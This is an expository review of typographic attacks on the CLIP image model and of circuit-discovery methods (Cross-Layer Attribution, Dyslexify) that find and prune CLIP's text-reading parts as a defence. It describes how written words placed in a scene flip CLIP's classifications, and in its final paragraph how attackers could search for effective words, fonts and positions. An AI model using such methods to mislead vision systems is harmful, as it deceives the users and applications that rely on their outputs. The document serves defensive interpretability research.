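# Automatically discovered visual circuits and typographic attacks on CLIP

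## Typographic attacks on CLIP and what a circuit is

CLIP is an image-recognition model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. It learned from pictures and their captions, and it classifies an image by finding the text label that fits it best. A typographic attack exploits a side effect of that training by putting a written word into the scene, so that CLIP classifies the image by the word instead of by what the image shows. In 2023, a group based at MIT looked for the part of CLIP that responds to writing, using a method that finds such parts automatically from a few example images, and then switched that part off. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) calls such a part a circuit. Whether the group found one depends on how "circuit" is defined and what counts as evidence for one.

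### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns text into a list of the same length. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The similarity of a picture and a text is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained both encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, raising the similarity of every picture to its own caption and lowering the similarity of the roughly one billion wrong pairings.

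To classify an image, the user writes down the possible answers, usually wrapped in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP encodes the image once and each label once, and turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(label j) = exp(s · cos(I, Tⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(I, Tₖ))

Here I is the image's arrow, Tⱼ is the arrow of label j, and s is a scale that the model learned in training. The sum runs over the user's list of labels, and CLIP can only answer from that list. A note stuck to an apple can therefore produce the answer "iPod" only if "iPod" is on the list. The procedure works well on ordinary photographs. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of object categories, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

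CLIP learned to read as an unintended result of its training, which rewards anything that helps match a picture with its caption. On the web, captions often repeat words printed in the picture, as with book covers, posters and advertisements. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) counted how often this happens in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. Text-recognition software found writing in 54.6% of the images. In about a third of all the pairs, the caption repeated at least one of the printed words exactly. When the researchers painted over the writing, CLIP's average image-caption similarity score fell from 0.336 to 0.297, but painting over random areas instead lowered it only to 0.326.

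These counts partly reflect which pairs CLIP scores as good matches, because the makers of LAION-2B used CLIP to remove badly matching pairs. OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection. Lin and colleagues got better evidence by training new CLIP models on subsets rich in repeated text. Those models became good at spotting text and lost most of their ability to classify anything else.

CLIP's ability to read text is also uneven. Radford and colleagues noticed this ability early in CLIP's development and measured it on five datasets. CLIP did best on digitally rendered words and poorly on street numbers, getting 51% right. On handwritten digits, it did worse than a simple classifier working on raw pixels. The MIT group's attack images use digitally overlaid words, the kind of text CLIP reads best.

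### The apple and the iPod

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, suggested attacking it with text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) tried this with household objects and handwritten notes. The attack "requires no more technology than pen and paper", according to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

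Goh and colleagues automated the attack to test it on more than one apple. They pasted a word at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted how often the top answer changed to the target class. "Trash" changed the answer to waste container 95.4% of the time, and "shark" changed it to great white shark 62.2% of the time. The words covered 7 to 8% of the pixels. The researchers had searched for words that worked, so these rates don't represent arbitrary words. The rates also come from a simple classifier fitted on top of CLIP's image encoder, whereas the apple was misclassified when CLIP compared the image with text labels.

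A third word in the test was "meow", which led CLIP to predict "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time. "Meow" is not the name of any class, so the image encoder connects the word with the animal rather than only matching strings of letters.

Goh and colleagues traced this to individual neurons, the small detectors that make up the network. One neuron near the end of the image encoder responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the printed word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$", and pasting dollar signs over a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. They called such neurons multimodal, a term from neuroscience, where researchers had found cells in human patients that respond to both Halle Berry's face and her written name.

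Multimodal neurons help explain why the attack works and why the vulnerability is hard to fix. Deleting the piggy-bank neuron would weaken CLIP's response to both dollar signs and piggy banks. A fix that spares object recognition has to act where CLIP still processes writing separately from objects, if such a place exists. Rajaram and colleagues assume it does. They describe CLIP's recognition of traffic lights as made up of at least an image detector and a text detector.

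### Neurons, layers and circuits

Each layer of a vision network computes its output from the output of the layer before. Here, a neuron in a convolutional layer means one channel, a filter that slides across the whole image and produces a map of where its pattern occurs and how strongly. The connections between neurons in neighbouring layers have weights, numbers set during training that determine how much activity in one neuron raises or lowers activity in another. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to edges and curves, and those in later layers to parts of objects and then to whole objects.

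Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying such networks the way a biologist studies cells, one neuron and one connection at a time. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features, often single neurons, and the weighted connections between them. Their best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an older network trained on ImageNet. A neuron in one of its later layers responds to cars. The three neurons in the previous layer with the largest weights into it respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. The weights also vary with position, so wheels excite the car neuron at the bottom of its field of view and windows excite it at the top. From these weights, one can work out roughly how the network recognises a car.

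Understanding a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work, because someone has to work out what each neuron responds to by generating images that excite it and looking through the photographs that excite it most. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence for a family of curve detectors, and described thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. A layer of CLIP has thousands of neurons. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 to estimate how many in the final convolutional layer made sense to a human.

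More staff would not fix everything, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them could reflect 25 possible relations between meanings. The car circuit has this problem one layer further on, where InceptionV1 has no pure car neuron and spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly respond to dogs, so a person following the largest weights can no longer trace it.

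### Automated search in language models

Researchers studying language models had the same problem and were the first to automate part of the work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which needs pairs of inputs. Each pair has a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt. For instance, given the clean prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the small language model GPT-2 continues with a number above 17. The corrupted prompt is nearly identical, but its starting year no longer rules out particular endings.

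ACDC runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every internal value. Then it runs the clean prompt and works backwards from the output, replacing the value of one connection at a time with the stored corrupted value. After each replacement, it measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the intact model using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The connections that remain are the circuit. For the war sentence, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2's 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

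The pairing matters because the two prompts share their grammar, length and topic, so a swap changes the information about the year and little else. The choice of corrupted input also strongly affects the result. On two tiny models built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did badly with corrupted inputs but recovered the circuit perfectly when Conmy and colleagues used zeros instead.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output, and that later parts of a network may rely on the component's usual average output. They got noisy results with zeros and used averages instead. The same concern applies to the MIT group's interventions on CLIP, which set neurons to zero.

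Input pairs are much harder to make for images than for text. One can swap a word in a sentence and leave the rest alone, but removing a car from a photograph also means changing its shadow, its reflections and the stretch of road behind it. Otherwise the edit leaves a smear that the network may respond to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep-learning theory, notes that this kind of swapping is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way. Rajaram and colleagues did need corrupted inputs for one side experiment on cars, and they used random pictures of bananas, which differ from pictures of sports cars in nearly every way.

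(Writing is something of an exception, since one can photograph an apple with and without its label. But a method for visual concepts in general can't count on that.)

The paper's own method, Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA), doesn't need pairs of clean and corrupted images. It takes a handful of images that show the concept and scores how strongly each neuron drives neurons in the next layer as the network processes those images. The choice of images matters more as a result. There are no corrupted images to cancel out what the pictures share by accident, so a common background or typeface can end up in the circuit along with the concept.

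### What would count as finding a circuit

If a method returns a set of neurons and someone claims that these neurons are how the network detects text, there are two obvious ways to check the claim.

A researcher can test a circuit by switching it off and checking whether the behaviour disappears (a removal test), or by switching off everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives (a keep-only test). *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on proteins, used the simplest form of keep-only test, setting every component outside the proposed circuit to zero.

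A part can be necessary without being sufficient. Taking the battery out of a torch turns off the light, so the battery is necessary. But a battery without the bulb, wires and switch produces no light, so it is not sufficient. Someone who ran only the removal test and concluded that the battery is how a torch makes light would overlook the other parts it needs.

The removal test can also miss a part that contributes. If the torch has a spare battery, wired so that either one can light the bulb alone, removing one changes nothing, and the test wrongly suggests that it plays no role. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point with logic gates: breaking one of two parts reveals its role when the result needs both, but not when either is enough. Real networks do have spares. Wang and colleagues traced by hand how GPT-2 picks the right name to finish a sentence,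 and found attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that take over the job only when the usual heads are disabled.

Removing part of a network can also eliminate an ability by damaging the network as a whole. A removal test is therefore evidence of a circuit only if the network's other abilities stay mostly intact.

Faithfulness is the score on the keep-only test and measures how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. If the battery, bulb and wires alone give nine tenths of the complete torch's brightness, they are fairly faithful to it. Wang and colleagues also require the circuit to contain every component the model uses for the task and no others. They report that their own circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

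Rajaram and colleagues use a less demanding definition, in which a circuit is a subgraph that builds an intermediate representation which later affects the output. They state that it need not account for most of the behaviour. They have a decent reason for this, since CLIP has no output that means "there is writing here", which makes a text detector hard to define by the model's output. But a circuit in this sense can pass every removal test and still be unable to produce the behaviour on its own. The paper's experiments are all removals, and none of them keeps the circuit while switching off the rest of the model.

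Rajaram and colleagues claim that CLA finds circuits that causally affect a model's output, and that editing these circuits can defend large pretrained models against attacks. Their headline figure is a rise in CLIP's accuracy from 3% to 87% on pictures of traffic lights with misleading text. They first presented the work as a poster at ATTRIB, a workshop on tracing model behaviour to its causes, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. It was not a main-conference paper, though the footer on its first page could give that impression. The first author, Achyuta Rajaram, was a pupil at Phillips Exeter Academy, and at 17 won the $250,000 first prize of the 2024 Regeneron Science Talent Search with the project, according to Society for Science's *The Top Ten 2024 Regeneron STS Winners*. The full text went up on arXiv on 22 April 2024, with a slightly narrower abstract. It describes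 finding the part of a network behind the recognition of a specific visual concept, instead of the part behind "a particular capability", as in the workshop version.

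## How the method finds a circuit, and its tests on Inception networks

Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA) scores how strongly neurons drive one another on the concept images, then keeps the k neurons in each layer that are best connected to each other. The user chooses the images, the layers and k. Besides CLIP, Rajaram and colleagues tested the method on two versions of InceptionV1. One was the ordinary network, in which researchers had already traced a car circuit by hand. The other was a retrained copy with classes designed by Rajaram's team.

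### The score

For a single image, the score of neuron m in layer i for neuron n in layer i+1 is

score(m, n) = |a_m| · ∂‖l_{i+1,n}(a_i)‖₂ / ∂a_m

Here a_i stands for all the activations of layer i, a_m for those of neuron m, and l_{i+1,n}(a_i) for the map that neuron n computes from them. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared values in that map, which gives one number for how strongly n responds. The fraction is a gradient, the rate at which that number rises as m becomes more active. CLA averages the scores over the concept images to produce a table with a row for each neuron in layer i and a column for each neuron in layer i+1.

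A neuron scores high only if both factors are large. A neuron that fires strongly on pictures of cars scores near zero if it has no influence on the next layer, and so does a neuron that has a lot of influence but doesn't fire on cars.

When activations are positive, activation times gradient is a linear estimate of how much n's response would fall if m were zero. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, measure that fall directly by zeroing each neuron in turn and recomputing the next layer. The estimate seems to compare well with the direct measurement. When they removed and restored connections in order of strength in the last block of ResNet-50, another image classifier, CLA's ranking gave slightly steeper curves than their own.

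(Since a_m is a whole map, the formula gives a value for every position in the image. Rajaram and colleagues don't specify how to reduce these to one number. Adding them up is the obvious choice.)

CLA keeps the gradient's sign, so if more activity in m makes n respond less, the score is negative and m falls to the bottom of the ranking. CLA circuits therefore tend to consist of neurons that excite one another and to leave out neurons that suppress. This omission matters for cars. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* that features that excite InceptionV1's car detector in their usual place, such as wheels at the bottom, inhibit it in the opposite place. The detector is selective partly because of this inhibition. CLA gives each pair of neurons a single number that combines both effects, and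 on photographs of upright cars the excitation presumably outweighs the inhibition.

Adding up scores can hide suppression in another way. A neuron that scores +5 for one circuit neuron and −5 for another has a total of zero, the same as a neuron that does nothing. Liu and colleagues found a similar case in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One neuron was very active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the answer "3" because strong positive and negative paths cancelled out.

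### Choosing the neurons

CLA starts by adding up each first-layer neuron's scores across the whole next layer and takes the k neurons with the largest totals. (The pseudocode swaps the two indices at this step, but the text beside it is clear.) In the second layer, it adds up each neuron's scores from the k neurons just chosen, takes the k neurons with the largest totals, and repeats this through the last layer.

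CLA then refines the guess with two sweeps. The backward sweep starts at the second-to-last layer and re-selects each layer's neurons by their total score for the circuit neurons in the next layer. The forward sweep re-selects each layer's neurons by their total score from the circuit neurons in the previous layer. CLA repeats both sweeps until a full round leaves the circuit unchanged.

Suppose there are two layers of three neurons each, and k is 1:

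| | Next-layer neuron 1 | Next-layer neuron 2 | Next-layer neuron 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

CLA starts with neuron 1, which has the largest row sum. Its highest score is 4, for next-layer neuron 2, so CLA adds that neuron to the circuit. On the backward sweep, CLA compares the scores in that neuron's column (4, 8 and 1) and replaces neuron 1 with neuron 2, which scores 8. The forward sweep keeps next-layer neuron 2, another round changes nothing, and CLA stops. Neuron 2 has less total influence than neuron 1, but it wins because all of its influence is on one neuron instead of spread over the whole next layer.

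The refinement doesn't always find the strongest connection. If the first row were 4, 3, 3, neuron 1 would still be the first guess, but its strongest connection would now be to next-layer neuron 1. No other neuron scores higher in that column, so CLA would stop at a connection of strength 4 and miss the one of strength 8.

With three or more layers, the procedure as written may not even converge. Each re-selection is based on only one neighbouring layer, so it can undo a choice that suited the other neighbour, and one can construct small score tables on which CLA alternates between two circuits forever. Rajaram and colleagues don't report either problem.

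No step of the method uses the model's final output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which compares CLA with a newer method, criticises this because a neuron can strongly affect the next layer and still matter little to the output. Rajaram and colleagues left the output out deliberately, so that they could trace concepts that the model has no output for.

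### Edge pruning and circuit pruning

After finding a circuit, Rajaram and colleagues disable it in one of two ways. In both, they first run the model normally on the image and store the activations.

Edge pruning cuts the connections between the circuit's first and second layers. On a second run, the method sets the circuit's first-layer neurons to zero and computes the next layer. It then resets every neuron in that layer outside the circuit to its value from the first run, so only the circuit's second-layer neurons are affected by the missing input. The model then computes its answer as usual.

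Circuit pruning, the method used on CLIP, sets the circuit's neurons to zero in every layer of the circuit and gives all the other neurons in those layers their stored values. The paper describes it as the more aggressive of the two methods, but it has less effect than it seems to.

In a circuit with one neuron in each of three successive layers, zeroing the first neuron disturbs the second layer. But the procedure then overwrites the entire second layer, setting the circuit neuron to zero and every other neuron to its normal value, which erases the disturbance. The same happens at the third layer, so the rest of the network receives normal third-layer values except for a single zero, as if only that neuron had been zeroed. Circuit pruning is therefore equivalent to zeroing only the circuit's neurons in its last layer. The neurons that CLA chose in earlier layers affect the result only because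 they helped determine which neurons it chose in the last one.

This equivalence holds when each layer receives only the previous layer's output, as in the successive modules of InceptionV1. The CLIP model in the study also has residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the processing. If the circuit's layers are whole blocks, the equivalence still holds because the shortcut's signal is added back before the block's output. If they are single convolutions inside a block, the effect of setting a value to zero in an earlier layer could bypass the overwriting through the shortcut.

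Only the actual code would show which it is. The abstract gives a public address for code and data, but *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that there was no public codebase and uses a version of CLA rebuilt from the pseudocode. The derivation here is also based on the pseudocode.

Edge pruning is a better test than circuit pruning of whether CLA has found a circuit, meaning neurons that are wired together. Its effect depends on the choice of neurons in both layers and on the connections between them. A set of unconnected neurons would pass the circuit-pruning test as long as the ones in the last layer mattered. But edge pruning stops at the second layer, so it doesn't test the choice of neurons in the third layer of a three-layer circuit.

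### Finding the car circuit automatically

Rajaram and colleagues checked CLA against the hand-traced car circuit. They ran CLA with k = 5 on 100 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, over three successive layers of InceptionV1, 4b, 4c and 4d. The resulting 15 neurons included all four from the hand-traced circuit, which are units 491, 237 and 373 in layer 4b and the car detector, unit 447 in layer 4c.

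This is good evidence that CLA picks out relevant neurons. Layer 4b has at least 492 neurons, so five picked at random would include all three known ones less than once in a million tries. CLA also had only the photographs to work from, whereas Olah and colleagues started from a car neuron they already knew and followed its largest weights. However, Rajaram and colleagues don't report whether the most active neurons on car photographs would have included the same four. If they do, this test is little evidence for the value of CLA's scores and sweeps.

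The other 11 neurons are harder to assess. Rajaram and colleagues describe them all as selective for car features and show the images that activate each one most. That description is a little surprising for layer 4d, where Olah and colleagues found the car signal spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. CLA may have found neurons there that Olah and colleagues overlooked. But it returns five neurons per layer regardless of how many carry the signal, and the images that activate a neuron most don't show everything it responds to.

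Rajaram and colleagues also used path patching to test whether the car circuit affects the model's answers. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes this technique, which feeds one input along some routes through a network and a different input along the rest. That paper uses it to replace everything outside a proposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives. Rajaram and colleagues instead replaced what was inside the circuit. They fed activations from a random picture of a banana along every path in it, while the rest of the network processed a sports car, and used KL divergence to measure how much the output changed.

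Patching the CLA circuit moved the output more than patching circuits chosen at random, by weight size, or by each neuron's effect on the car classes at the output. The last of these is a reasonably strong baseline, since it uses the same output that the test measures. Rajaram and colleagues show the result only as curves, and they interpret the larger shift as more complete removal of the concept. KL divergence can't establish that, because it rises whether the model has lost "car" specifically or its output has been disrupted more generally. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that such a finding generally doesn't transfer beyond the dataset it came from, which here is sports cars with bananas as the replacement.

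### CatFish, a dataset with known parts

Nobody knows the full list of neurons that detect cars in an ordinary network, so there is no known correct circuit to compare results against. Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset called CatFish to get closer to having one. They picked ten ImageNet classes that differ clearly in meaning: tabby cat, tench (a fish), sports car, hotpot, shopping cart, petri dish, pajama, loafer, joystick and guillotine. They joined these into 20 paired classes, such as tabby-pajama. Each image contains one picture from each class in the pair, shrunk to 100 by 100 pixels and placed without overlap on a plain 300 by 300 background.

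The training set had 3,000 images per class, 60,000 in total. The validation and test sets used different source photographs. The researchers then took InceptionV1, already trained on ImageNet, and retrained it to name the pair of objects in each image. The network has to recognise both objects to tell tabby-pajama from tabby-joystick and from tench-pajama, so "tabby" and "pajama" should exist as intermediate concepts inside it.

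To find the circuit for one concept, they ran CLA on 25 images that each showed two pictures of that concept, such as two tabbies. They searched the last three layers, where an earlier labelling method had found neurons with recognisable meanings. They then applied edge pruning and measured accuracy separately on classes that contain the concept and classes that don't.

They compared CLA with three simpler ways of choosing the same number of neurons:

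- Random neurons made almost no difference when pruned.
- Neurons with the largest weights made almost no difference either.
- The neurons most active on the concept images lowered accuracy on the classes containing the concept, but CLA's neurons lowered it much more.

Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly whether the removed neurons were chosen by CLA or were the most active ones, because the pruned network stopped wrongly predicting classes that contain the removed concept. The paper shows all of these results as curves over a range of circuit sizes and gives no numbers in the text, so "much more" can't be made precise.

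The comparison with the most active neurons matters most because it tests whether using the gradient helps, and it seems to. The two methods chose largely different neurons, which suggests that many neurons fire strongly on a concept without affecting the answer. But edge pruning favours CLA, because it cuts the connections between the first two layers, and CLA chooses neurons for the strength of those connections. The other method picks the most active neurons in each layer separately, and these could greatly affect the answer through connections that edge pruning leaves intact. Zeroing both sets of neurons would have been a fairer test.

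The most convincing CatFish result comes from pruning the sports-car circuit. When Rajaram and colleagues then showed the network images of a sports car with a loafer, it was roughly equally likely to choose any class that included a loafer. A poster on the project by Rajaram lists five of these classes, so an even split would put about 20% of the answers on the correct one. The network still recognised the loafer but could no longer identify the sports car, whereas general damage would have spread its answers over all 20 classes.

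Pruning larger and larger tabby circuits steadily lowered the probability of the correct class. This gradual decline makes it possible to remove a concept partially, but it also means that the method doesn't reveal how big the tabby circuit is.

Rajaram and colleagues then ran CLA on whole classes, again with 25 images each, to see how concepts combine. They measured overlap as the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The tabby-pajama circuit, with 2k neurons per layer, overlapped heavily with the union of the tabby and pajama circuits, which had k neurons per layer each. The tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick circuits shared five neurons across the three layers, and the images that activate those five most strongly show tabbies.

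The researchers conclude that concept circuits combine directly to form class circuits. The overlap supports a weaker claim, that the network uses the same tabby neurons whatever the tabby appears with. Every tabby-pajama image contains a complete tabby and a complete pajama side by side, so CLA would probably select both sets of neurons even if the network had not yet combined them.

A last check tested how much the circuit depends on k, the number of neurons per layer. CLA starts from scratch for each value of k, so a circuit of 55 neurons per layer need not contain the circuit of 50, but in practice it contains most of it. The overlap between circuits of successive sizes never fell below 0.85, and was lowest for very small circuits. For circuits of 50 and 55, the overlap would be 50/55, or 0.91, if the larger contained all of the smaller, and 0.85 if it contained about 48 of the 50 neurons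 in each layer. The exact choice of k therefore matters little. The check used the same concept images throughout, so it didn't test how different images would affect the circuit.

### From pasted pairs to ordinary networks

CatFish is most useful as a basic check that CLA works. If CLA had failed to find the tabby neurons here, there would be little reason to trust it on CLIP. Its success is weaker evidence, because the dataset makes the concepts easy to separate. The paired concepts don't overlap in the image or share a background, and Rajaram and colleagues chose them to be unlike each other. Each was also one of InceptionV1's original output classes, so the network had already learned to detect it.

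The answer key specifies what the network must recognise to get the labels right, but not which neurons recognise it. The pruning results can therefore show that a CLA circuit matters for "tabby" and for little else, but not that it is complete, because every test only removes part of the network.

Ordinary concepts are harder to separate than those in CatFish. A wheel is part of a car and nearly always appears with one, so photographs of cars can't separate "wheel" from "car" the way pasted pairs separate "tabby" from "pajama". InceptionV1 also stores cars partly in dog neurons, and pruning those would presumably harm its recognition of dogs, but CatFish doesn't test for that kind of sharing. Overlaid text is more like the CatFish pairs than most concepts are, since someone has pasted it onto an unrelated picture. The CatFish results are therefore more encouraging for the CLIP experiment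 than for finding, say, the part of a network that recognises rust.

Rajaram and colleagues say CLA's main limitation is that the circuit's shape is fixed. The user sets the number of neurons in each layer, k, in advance, and CLA treats every chosen neuron as connected to every chosen neuron in the next layer. If a concept needs three neurons in one layer and 40 in another, setting k to 20 for both adds 17 irrelevant neurons to the first and leaves out half of those needed in the second. The researchers suggest that future versions should choose k automatically for each layer.

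A second limitation, given in Rajaram's poster, is that CLA needs a well-defined set of concept images. It merges whatever those images have in common into one circuit and can't separate the parts afterwards. Kwon and colleagues designed their method to avoid this. From a single picture of a scoreboard, it extracted 17 circuits, including one for flags and one for the clock.

The choice of images may also affect the result more than a user would expect. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) group CLA with methods that keep a fixed number of top-scoring neurons. They warn that, with current circuit-finding methods in general, swapping a few images for equally good ones can change the circuit unpredictably.

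## Removing the text-reading parts of CLIP

Rajaram and colleagues tested their method on CLIP with a single task, telling red traffic lights from green ones in pictures that also carried the name of the wrong colour. CLIP got 3% of the pictures right. After the researchers pruned the text-reading circuit that CLA had found, CLIP got 87% right.

### The traffic-light experiment

Rajaram and colleagues used three sets of images. The first has real red and green traffic lights, which they found by using CLIP to search LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion image-caption pairs. The second has ImageNet photographs with the text "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" pasted over them in a random size, colour and position. The third has real traffic lights with text naming the opposite colour. They used 50 images to find circuits and 100 to test them.

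The researchers presumably ran CLA on the second set, the only one with writing and no traffic lights, though they don't say so. This set suits CLA because its photographs have little in common except the pasted words. But those words are always the same two phrases, so the circuit might respond to writing in general or mainly to phrases about traffic lights. Because the attack uses the same phrases, the experiment is only weak evidence that the pruned CLIP would resist a note reading "iPod".

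The researchers tried layers 2, 3 and 4 of CLIP with a range of values for k, and removed each circuit by setting its neurons to zero (circuit pruning). The 87% comes from layer 3, where they report pruning 6% of the edges. They don't name the CLIP model, but it is probably a ResNet, the convolutional type of CLIP, judging by the numbered layers, channels and residual connections.

They explain this by proposing two detectors, one for lights and one for text. When the two conflict, the text detector nearly always determines the output, so removing it should make the output depend on the light detector.

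### What 87% can show

The task has only two possible answers, so if pruning had wrecked CLIP, it would score about 50%, assuming the test set has as many red lights as green ones. The pruned CLIP scored well above that, with 87 out of 100 (95% confidence interval roughly 79% to 92%). Information about the light's colour evidently survived the pruning, and the writing lost most of its influence.

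A model could also score 100% without using the light by always answering the opposite of the writing, since the writing on every attacked picture names the wrong colour. It's hard to see why pruning would make a model do this. High accuracy on traffic lights without writing would rule it out. The researchers had such pictures but don't report the accuracy on them.

They also don't report two tests that would check their explanation directly. If the pruned neurons are the text detector, the pruned CLIP should be unable to classify the ImageNet photographs by their pasted phrases. If the two detectors are separate, pruning the image detector instead should leave CLIP able to read the phrases but unable to judge the lights.

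The most important missing result is CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images after the interventions. Rajaram and colleagues describe their interventions as "minimally destructive to model performance", but the only figures they give for CLIP are for attacked traffic lights. Telling red from green is easy, so a network could still do it after losing the finer abilities needed to tell one breed of dog from another.

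### How much of CLIP the pruning removed

Six per cent of the edges, or connections between neurons, sounds like very little, but CLA's circuits are fully connected from one layer to the next. Rajaram and colleagues call these "dense circuits" on their poster. If two layers have n neurons each and the circuit has k in each, the circuit contains k² of the n² possible edges:

k² / n² = 0.06, so k / n = √0.06 ≈ 0.245

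The circuit would then include about 24.5% of the neurons in each layer. This calculation assumes that the layers are equally wide, which fits the researchers' drawing of the layer-3 circuit, where residual connections link equivalent channels. It also assumes that they counted edges this way, and confirming that would require the code.

Setting a quarter of a layer's channels to zero is a substantial change to a network, so the lack of figures for ordinary images is more of a problem. The change also needs to be compared with pruning the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Rajaram and colleagues made that comparison on CatFish but report none for CLIP.

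They don't mention using a separate set of images to choose the layer and k, either. Picking the best of many settings on the same 100 test pictures would make the result look somewhat better than it is. But the sampling error on each score is only about three percentage points, so this could inflate the 87% by a few points but couldn't produce the 84-point rise.

Earlier work had also removed text neurons. In 2022 Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CLA, introduced MILAN, a method for describing neurons in natural language. According to Rajaram and colleagues, MILAN's defence ablates every unit that appears to recognise text in ImageNet's validation images. They present CLA as more efficient because it needs only 50 images. They don't compare the two methods on the traffic lights, so it is unclear whether tracing connections finds better neurons to remove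 than listing the ones that respond to text.

### Attention heads that carry text

Later studies made several of the missing comparisons, but on a different kind of CLIP. Most CLIP models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and keep a list of numbers for each one. Attention heads collect information from the patches into an additional list, the class token, which becomes the representation of the whole picture. A pasted word can change the answer only if some heads carry information about it from the patches to the class token.

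In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first looked for where in the network information about the pasted word reaches the class token. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to predict the object in the picture and one to predict the pasted word. Accuracy on objects rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy on words stayed low through the first half of the network, then climbed steeply and passed 99% at the last layer in every model. Because the two kinds of information build up differently across layers, it may be possible to block one without the other.

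They then pasted words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell on the patches with writing. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched heads off one at a time by setting what each head adds to the class token to zero. They kept a head off if accuracy on attacked images improved. They stopped before accuracy on clean images had fallen by a full point, or after ten heads in a row did not improve accuracy on attacked images.

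The circuits are small, from 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model to 29 of 288, or 10.1%, in the next size up. Removing them raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points on images with added text from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photographs of objects with sticky notes, which were not used to choose the heads. On clean ImageNet-100 images, accuracy fell by less than one point in all five models, though one model lost 1.2 points on food images and 1.7 on aircraft images.

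Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' influence gradually. A head can direct the class token's attention at the patches or back at the class token itself, where it picks up nothing new. The attack steadily weakened as the researchers shifted attention away from the patches, and grew stronger as they shifted it back. This is better evidence than deletion alone, because general damage to the network would be unlikely to make the attack's strength follow these shifts in both directions. One head in the smallest model even worked as a rough detector of writing. Its attention to the patches was higher on images with added text, and the clean images that also produced high attention contained watermarks and copyright tags.

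On one set of skin-lesion images, misleading labels cut the accuracy of a CLIP-based melanoma classifier from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the text heads switched off, the classifier's accuracy was 81.4% on the same attacked images.

The main competing method in these tests was Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method by Azuma and Matsui that leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns an extra token to put before the text labels. Hufe and colleagues compared the two on one model. Dyslexify gained more on two of the three sticky-note sets (17 points against 8, and 15 against 10), while Defense-Prefix gained more on the third (32 points against 10) and did slightly better on two of the three clean datasets.

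At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues also tested a much cruder defence than Dyslexify. They ran text-detection software on each picture and blurred any writing it found before passing the picture to CLIP. On ImageNet-100 with added text, this beat Dyslexify in all five models, by 2 to 11 points, and it changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 points. Blurring has to run on every image, whereas switching off heads adds no computation once it's done. But blurring is probably the better first choice for anyone who only wants a classifier that ignores writing.

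The comparison also helps to measure how separable text reading is. Blurring hides about as much of the object as the writing did, so the difference between the two defences is mostly the influence the writing still has after the heads are removed. That difference is a few points in most of the models and 11 in one. The models could also still read to some extent. Their accuracy at recognising printed words fell by 8 to 30 points, but the largest model got 54% right when choosing from a short list of words.

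Dyslexify protects only the class token. Many systems that combine CLIP with a language model, such as LLaVA, also use the lists for individual patches, which still contain information about the writing. Hufe and colleagues also didn't test adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a particular defence. They argue that this isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise a written word. This argument seems weak, because an attacker can try many words, fonts and positions and keep the ones that work, much as Goh and colleagues did with words.

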